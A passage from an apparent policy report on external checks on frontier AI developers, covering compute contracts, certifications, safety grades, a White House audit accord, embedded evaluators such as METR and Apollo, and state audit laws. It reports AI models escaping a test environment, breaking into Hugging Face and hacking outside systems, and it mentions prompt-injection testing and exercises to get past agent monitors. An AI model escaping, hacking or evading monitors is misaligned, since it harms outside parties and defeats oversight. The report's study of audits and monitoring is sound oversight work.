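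Long contracts guarantee a supplier revenue but give it little leverage later. A supplier that has promised capacity until 2033 cannot threaten to withdraw it in 2028 over a safety practice that the contract does not mention. It would have to include the condition from the start and specify that violating it is a breach. Press accounts of these contracts describe no such term. SpaceX, by contrast, can make a powerful threat to withdraw capacity every few months, but it has not stated a rule for when it would do so.

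The cloud companies also have a conflict of interest. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models while investing in Anthropic and selling its products. Anthropic warned in the draft that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. But a supplier that owns shares in its customer would lose both rent and some of the value of its stake by cutting the customer off.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on all its computing suppliers. It has written software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide land, power and data-centre staff while Anthropic itself leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. If the plan works, a threat from any one supplier will matter less, just as a threat from any one investor mattered less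 once Anthropic had many others.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic will stay at Colossus. According to an unconfirmed account of an analyst meeting, circulated in November, Anthropic would leave by mid-2027. A week later, Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. That is about six times the total capacity SpaceX reported at the end of September, and Anthropic has announced no such order, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* points out. Both companies may be bargaining in public before the notice periods open.

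A younger developer has fewer sources of computing power to choose from. Reflection AI, which builds open models, agreed in June 2026 to rent chips in Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The reported terms let either side end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Nvidia, which made the chips, had also invested $800 million in Reflection. Reflection would have struggled to refuse a safety condition from SpaceX or Nvidia, but the reported terms include none.

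### Public compute for smaller developers

Developers that cannot afford commercial prices can apply for time on computers that governments own or subsidise. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers, runs AI Factories that offer free time to start-ups and other small companies. Under the 2025 terms, applicants had to be based in the EU or an associated country and could receive up to 50,000 chip-hours through a fast-track application, about as much as the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 provide in 14 minutes.

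The EU has asked for more in return for larger awards. In its Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million hours of supercomputer time, about as much computing time as Colossus 1 provides in a day and a half. They had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. The newer Frontier AI Grand Challenge is meant for much larger open models.

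India mostly subsidises the rental of privately owned chips. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, pays up to 40% of the rental cost. In April 2025 it selected Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large model for Indian languages and allocated it 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. That is equivalent to a little over three days' use of Colossus 1. Sarvam said it would build and run the model in India.

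These public bodies have considerable leverage over the companies they help, because few of those companies could pay for the same compute themselves. The bodies have used this leverage mainly for industrial policy, to get open, local models that work well in the languages they want supported. Requiring an independent safety test would be a small burden on recipients compared with the benefit of free or subsidised chips.

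The test would have to come before release, though. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, taking away the developer's computing time will not undo the release, so a funder that requires open release gives up much of its power to respond to dangers discovered later. A government may also hesitate to withdraw computing time from a developer it has picked as a national champion.

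Public compute is also too scarce to keep a developer dependent on it for long. A start-up that does well on a few thousand subsidised chips will soon need far more, and private investors will probably offer to pay for them. By the time the start-up reaches the frontier, it will be renting from companies like SpaceX.

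## Certificates and seals that AI companies already hold

Some customers want an outside body to check an AI supplier before they buy, and AI companies can already apply to several certification schemes. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, a standard from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The nonprofit Fairly Trained gives a seal to models whose developers had the right to use all their training data.

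| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Fairly Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | Procedures for managing AI, within a stated scope | An agent's behaviour under attack, and the company's controls | Rights to a model's training data |
| Checker | A certifier, often an accredited one | AIUC and an auditor it has approved | Fairly Trained |
| Payer | The applicant | The applicant | The applicant |
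| Holders include | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | ElevenLabs, Intercom, UiPath, Fieldguide, Cursor | Mostly small music companies |
| Benefit to the holder | Evidence for business customers | A badge, a test report and access to insurance | A seal for buyers who object to unlicensed training |

Applicants pay in all three schemes. In Gujarat, auditors whom plants chose and paid gave false pollution reports, so it matters what stops each of these checkers from pleasing its clients.

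### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) explains that the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The standard includes a checklist of controls but does not mandate specific ones, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Each company picks the controls that fit its own risk assessment and justifies in writing any it leaves out.

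Auditors who certify AI developers check whether a developer followed its own procedures, but do not judge whether its model is safe enough to release. Suppose two developers discover that their new models give some help to people trying to make a toxin. One withholds its model, and the other releases its model with a filter that blocks most such requests. Both could keep their certificates if they had assessed the risk, given someone authority to decide and recorded the reasons. CEPA warns that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

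A certificate applies only to the scope written on it. The frontier developers known to hold one describe their scopes as follows:

- Anthropic says its certificate covers its AI management system, and publishes the certificate in its online Trust Center.
- OpenAI's covers its consumer and business AI products and models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, which cites OpenAI's security page.
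- Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have certified parts of their AI operations.

CEPA's list of holders does not include Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, though it may be incomplete.

Google's certificate covers products that customers use and does not mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that trains the Gemini models. OpenAI's is broader because its scope includes models, but auditors still certify only the company's procedures. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, an ISO auditor would have checked whether OpenAI had a procedure for such incidents and had followed it. The company could have passed that check and still had a dangerous model.

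### Rules for the certifiers

Auditors who can assess a factory's quality controls may know little about AI. ISO therefore published a second standard in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general rules for certifiers and requires auditors of AI management systems to have specialised knowledge. *Auditing AI management systems* (2025), a notice from Estonia's standards body, EVS, says they need it because AI raises unusual problems in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency.

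Britain's national accreditation body approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. The American body ANAB gave its first such accreditation to Schellman, an auditing firm. A certifier that passes everyone risks losing its accreditation and the clients who want an accredited certificate. This is a real safeguard, but an accreditation body can review only a sample of a certifier's work, and the client still chooses its auditor.

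European law may soon favour a different standard, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026 for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create that presumption. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, and points out that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

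### How AIUC-1 tests agents

AIUC-1 covers the product as well as the company's procedures. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC tests the agent by attacking it and issues the certificate, while Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC authorised, collects evidence about the company's controls and writes a detailed report (Schellman, 2026). BSI now offers the audit too.

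Testers try to make an agent invent facts, leak confidential data or do something it should refuse to do. In a common attack called prompt injection, they hide instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, says in *What is AIUC-1* that it put its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Many tests are variations on the same attack, so the total overstates how much they cover. Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, argues in *AIUC-1 Explained* that the number of tests matters less than whether they suit the agent's own tools and permissions.

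In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Cursor employee Moras describes two rounds of tests on the coding tool. Evaluators checked whether its agents would write insecure code, run destructive commands or expose secrets such as passwords. They used a "representative enterprise configuration", but each customer can adjust the safeguards, so a customer with looser settings would be using a configuration that the evaluators had not tested.

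Agents must pass new tests at least every quarter, and the company must pass a full audit every year. AIUC also updates the standard quarterly. This schedule suits fast-changing products better than ISO's yearly visits, though three months is still a long gap by Brundage and colleagues' criteria. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a failed quarterly test, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly a company would lose its certificate after one.

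The other holders include Intercom, which automates customer service; UiPath, which automates office work; and Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models. Mindgard reports that two of these early holders, ElevenLabs and UiPath, also gave technical advice on the standard they were certified against.

### The link between certificate and insurance

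AIUC wants the certificate to help companies buy insurance. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) says the audit results affect both the price of cover and whether a company can get it. In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers losses such as those caused when an agent gives a customer wrong information. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says insurers offered it based on the test results. The tests give insurers some of the information they otherwise lack about a client's controls.

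The arrangement also creates conflicts of interest. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also approves the auditors, a job that national accreditation bodies do for ISO/IEC 42001. The applicant chooses its auditor and, since AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", decides which of its products to submit. Zeltser compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies were paid by their clients for ratings that proved far too generous.

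AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused many claims. This is partly right, but AIUC has a weaker incentive than an insurer. According to Mindgard, AIUC is reportedly not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, a partner such as the insurer Beazley pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission, which may be larger when claims are low. In a hypothetical case, a company pays $100,000 a year for cover and AIUC keeps $15,000. If the company's agent causes a $2 million loss, the insurer pays it. AIUC might lose a bonus and, if such losses were frequent, its partner. In the short run, a lenient test could bring AIUC more certificates and more policies.

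Beazley, or whichever insurer pays the claims, has good reason to check AIUC's work. The AI Frontiers essay on referees proposes a similar arrangement, in which developers would be required to carry liability insurance so that insurers risked their own capital if they misjudged the danger. AIUC's version is voluntary and covers the ordinary failures of business software. A policy for a voice agent gives anyone little reason to investigate whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

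AIUC also has ties to Anthropic, a frontier developer. One founder, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and the other, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC's first funding round, which raised $15 million in 2025. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that a later round raised $40 million. These ties bring expertise, but they would be awkward if AIUC had to certify an agent made by Anthropic or one of its rivals.

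Insurance can strongly influence how companies behave when the businesses they deal with require it. Nearly all the world's major oil terminals require tankers to carry liability cover. According to CSIS, when insurers withdrew this cover from ships carrying Iranian oil, the ships could not unload and Iran's exports plummeted. If large companies refused to use uninsured AI agents, AIUC-1 or a similar standard could become almost a requirement for selling agents. So far, there is little sign that large companies are refusing.

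### Fairly Trained

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, launched the Fairly Trained certification in January 2024. He had resigned from Stability AI because it argued that developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission. To get the seal, a developer must own its training data, license it, or use material that is in the public domain or under a suitable open licence. The seal covers only consent to the use of training data, not whether a model is dangerous.

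Nine companies held the seal at its launch, most of them in music. The first large language model to earn it came two months later from 273 Ventures, a small company that had trained the model on legal, financial and regulatory documents. No frontier developer is known to hold the seal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have argued in court that copyright law lets them train on books and articles without the owners' consent, the position Newton-Rex resigned over. To qualify, they would have to license or discard much of their data and retrain their models.

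In the earlier inequality, c would be many billions of dollars for a frontier developer, while V − O, the extra business that the seal brought in, would probably be small. A start-up that already licenses its music pays little more than the fee. The seal's criterion is demanding and anyone can understand it, so the seal attracts companies that already meet it and changes little at companies that don't. ISO/IEC 42001 attracts the largest developers partly because each can satisfy it in its own way.

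### Grades for companies that did not apply

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades the leading developers about twice a year, whether or not they ask to be graded. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, whistleblowing and plans for existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, came from public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered.

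Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
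| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

In the area of existential safety, no company did better than D+.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies with the best grades, all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so adverse selection does not seem to be a serious problem for that certificate. But the sample is only nine companies, and the certificate may not have made any of them safer. The top three all sell to large businesses and can afford big compliance departments, which would help them get both the certificate and good grades.

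No company pays for its grade, which removes the main source of capture. But the institute has its own views, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised to call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These two indicators cannot explain an F, but a company that disagrees with the institute has some grounds for discounting the result. The graders also depend on what a company chooses to reveal, whereas an ISO auditor can interview its staff.

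There is little evidence that low grades change what companies do. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, three stayed the same and four got worse. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, the sort of change that raises a grade. But the institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law is a likelier cause than the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The trend in grades is also uncertain because the summer edition added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to harm.

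The survey may have had more effect than the grades, since five companies gave written answers about matters such as whistleblowing and their internal use of unreleased models. A low grade harms a developer only if customers, employees or lawmakers act on it.

### Voluntary regimes in other American industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares the security rules that American companies follow in fields such as nuclear power, electricity, health care and payment cards. Some of these regimes are voluntary, and they work only if companies think the benefits of taking part, such as government contracts, outweigh the cost.

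For years, the electricity industry had voluntary standards, written by an industry body called NERC. Utilities had a shared interest in common standards because one badly protected utility can endanger the whole grid, but some still did not fully comply. NERC itself then lobbied for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

Letting companies vouch for themselves also worked poorly. American defence contractors once only had to declare that they met the Pentagon's cybersecurity requirements. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors must now undergo outside assessment. When the government began to audit health-care organisations, it found similar failings.

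Payment cards provide the most encouraging precedent for private certification. The card industry wrote its own security standard, and shops that want to accept cards can hardly ignore it. But researchers found that some of the tools used to scan for compliance missed known weaknesses, and that companies with serious unresolved problems had received certificates. AI has no obvious equivalent of the card networks. The closest may be the big cloud companies, which sell other developers' models to businesses and could refuse to offer uncertified ones, though they would lose sales by doing so.

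Mitch and colleagues sketch an AI certification scheme run by the industry itself. They rate both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance as medium-low, and rate both as high for mandatory standards. They expect an industry-run scheme to set lenient requirements to avoid discouraging developers from joining, but think developers who helped write the rules might follow them more sincerely. Their ratings are informed judgements, because too little public data exists on how secure companies became under each regime to determine which works best. The study concerns protection against theft and attack, which is only part of AI safety.

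### Do business customers insist on certificates?

Much of the evidence that customers require certificates comes from companies that profit from them. Bright Defense says ISO/IEC 42001 is becoming a requirement that buyers set for suppliers. Schellman says purchasing departments are slow because each one does its own risk assessment, and that a common standard would replace these assessments. Zeltser, who sells neither audits nor certificates, is more cautious. He writes that the clearest reason to pursue AIUC-1 "would be buyers asking for it", and suggests that a vendor might also pursue it early to establish trust.

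Companies' decisions to seek certificates are better evidence of the certificates' commercial value than certifiers' claims. Cursor, which says that 70% of the Fortune 500 use its product, used to list only a SOC 2 report, a common American attestation of a company's general security controls. By late August 2026 it had added AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026). A fast-growing company probably wouldn't go through three certifications unless it expected them to help sales. UiPath also holds the two AI certificates, AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, and used Schellman as the auditor for both, IT Brief UK reports.

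This demand may not be firm. Mitch and colleagues found that when approvals were slow, some American government agencies used cloud services that lacked the required security authorisation. A company that badly wants the newest model may likewise use it without a certificate. No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has lost a large contract because it lacked an AI certificate.

Even when customers insist on a certificate, a developer has a financial reason to meet only those conditions that cost less than losing it. Suppose a developer would lose $600 million in profit a year without its certificate. It would readily pay $2 million for audits. But if the certifier began to require safety work that delayed new models and cost $800 million a year, the developer would do better to give up the certificate or find a more lenient certifier. Customers are also likely to ask for what protects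 them, such as accurate answers and data confidentiality. They have much less reason to pay for precautions against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

For a developer with few business customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, V − O is close to zero and the certificate gives nobody leverage. A developer that lets anyone download its models is in a similar position, because many of its users never sign a contract with it. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI all received failing grades in July 2026, and customers who object can only buy from someone else.

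## Auditors hired by developers: the White House accord and Connecticut's pilot

On 29 September 2026, about two months after xAI received its failing grade, President Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives and then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. These six American companies promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. DeepSeek and Mistral, which had also received failing grades, did not sign.

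### The White House accord

The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
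3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes text in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review.

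The companies still had a reason to sign. OpenAI's agents had hacked several outside systems, including an Australian government website, and more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who wanted stricter limits on AI. Eastland describes the accord in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* as an attempt to answer this concern without new government rules. If the companies had refused, they might have faced a stricter law later. That threat probably gave the White House some leverage, though it asked for little that Anthropic and OpenAI had not already promised.

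The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
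| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to have independent directors review whether it is keeping to the accord |

Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. An auditor hired this early could help make the standards stricter, but would then be judging controls it had helped to design. The board review is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

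The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the audit could then take a year. The accord also leaves open who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, which tests it should run and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. If an auditor reports a serious danger, the board committee should see that the company deals with it, but nothing requires the committee to stop a release.

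Some auditors may also face political pressure. Eastland reports that administration officials distrusted several of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Auditors do not need White House approval under the accord, but a company that wants the administration's goodwill might avoid hiring one that officials dislike.

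### What embedded assessors can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI had begun negotiating with outside assessors before they signed the accord. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised evaluators editorial independence, and Sam Altman promised them access similar to an employee's.

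In private, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly asked for much more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October the companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival. Proposals included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions accurately, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

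Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

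Few assessors get these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. That is understandable for a company guarding secrets, but it means a new evaluator has to please Anthropic before it can publish freely.

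OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, it offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California had recently sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
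|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
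| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the agreed scope was smaller, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Within that scope, METR can choose its own priorities and experiments. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on a further agreement about scope.

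Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the gaps affect what readers can judge. The rule on interviews is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which warns readers, but they can't tell from that alone whether it was serious.

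OpenAI also keeps some control over assessors' conversations with its employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who thinks a manager is hiding a danger will be slow to come forward under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

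These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual members of the assessment teams and the people they interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but makes the more important criticism that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. Checking that is an auditor's most basic job, and the accord's third layer comes close to calling for it.

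Goodfire is also awkwardly placed to assess OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests that it values its independence, but OpenAI might still buy it one day. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work resembles that of an ordinary contractor. The work may well make OpenAI safer, but the public will not learn much from it about whether to trust OpenAI.

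### What a small team can find

Limited access can still produce useful results. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found new weaknesses. In both exercises, the question was narrow enough for a few skilled people to answer by trying to get past the monitors.

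Wider investigations are much harder with so few people. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a third researcher investigate. They got two days on site, then four more over two further visits. The team had so much material to read that it gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

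METR's team at Anthropic has more time, but it faces the same problem every week. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Big banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell's firm sells security services and might gain from demand for bigger audits, but six people cannot read everything that a company of Anthropic's size produces, so they have to choose what to leave out.

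### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company. Without such levels, two companies could each announce that an independent auditor had found no serious problems, even if one auditor had spent a week testing a finished model and the other had spent a year reading internal records.

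At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best auditing available in January 2026, and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Reaching that level would require new technical methods as well as more access.

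The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, so a high level does not mean that the developer is safe. An AAL-2 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's controls were poor.

METR's position at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, because METR's staff can look through internal systems themselves and comment on the company's practices. OpenAI's assessors have deep access to some material, but each one studies a small part of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, even if Apollo showed convincingly that OpenAI's models do not work against their developers, that would not show whether a foreign government could steal the models, or whether managers had overruled staff who wanted to delay a release.

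The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would include models that a company uses only internally. The auditors would set their own criteria. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence the conclusions, and its board would receive the full report even if the public saw a shortened one.

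Brundage and colleagues doubt that market demand alone will bring developers to these levels. They suggest using audits in government procurement, and they also want governments to require explicit insurance for AI risks when buying from frontier developers. They ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from ordinary policies, because developers have little reason to buy AI-specific cover while they can hope their existing policies will pay.

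Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could do this auditing, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, so they have an interest in demand for it. Contributors did not necessarily agree with every claim. The proposal to separate strong audits from weak ones is still persuasive, and it could embarrass some of these organisations if their own audits turned out to be AAL-1.

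### Connecticut's pilot and its rivals

Connecticut is trying to give developers a reason to seek an audit without requiring one. Under its pilot, the state can license up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify AI developers against set outcomes. An outcome might be, for example, that a model gives no practical help to someone making a toxin, and the developer decides how to achieve it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

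A certificate would help the developer in court if someone sued it over harm caused by its AI. It would not give the developer full immunity, so an injured person could still win.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of a lawsuit over $1 billion of harm, and would lose 60% of the time without a certificate. Its expected cost would be $30 million a year. If a certificate cut its chance of losing to 40%, the expected cost would fall to $20 million. The certificate would be worth $10 million a year (V − O in the earlier inequality), and the developer would accept certification that cost less than that.

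Full immunity would be worth $30 million, so it would persuade developers to accept stricter certification. But a developer with immunity would not reduce its liability by taking precautions beyond those required for the certificate, and the people it injured would get nothing even if the IVO had made a mistake. Under Connecticut's approach, the certified developer still expects to lose $20 million a year and can reduce that loss by preventing accidents. However, developers have less incentive to join. A developer that thinks courts are unlikely to hold it responsible for what its users do will find the certificate worth very little.

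California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, a bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original version would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill failed. Critics of such proposals object most to the legal protection, because a lenient certifier would approve an unsafe product and also make it harder for the people it harmed to recover their losses.

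The proposed FRONTIER Act would instead require such audits of the largest developers. It would cover those that could otherwise opt out, which neither Connecticut's pilot nor the accord can do. It would also remove the need to offer developers legal protection in return for their cooperation.

Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits, though not by IVOs. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* explains that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Starting on 1 January 2028, an independent third party must audit their compliance every year. New York requires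 only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

The law settles some of what the White House accord leaves open. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, developers must publish a redacted summary of each audit and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and the state's attorney general, who can take developers to court. The attorney general will therefore receive an auditor's unwelcome findings even if they are redacted from the public summary.

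But the revenue threshold excludes young developers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train a very dangerous model without needing an audit in Illinois. Conditions from funders and compute suppliers remain the only checks of this kind on such companies, though Safe Superintelligence has had little trouble raising money.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois was asking private companies to make "highly subjective determinations". *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents a similar complaint, that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Illinois has left about eighteen months for one to develop, which may be enough for auditors to learn to check whether a company followed its published framework. Judging whether the framework is good would take expertise that few people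 have, and many of them work for the leading developers.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

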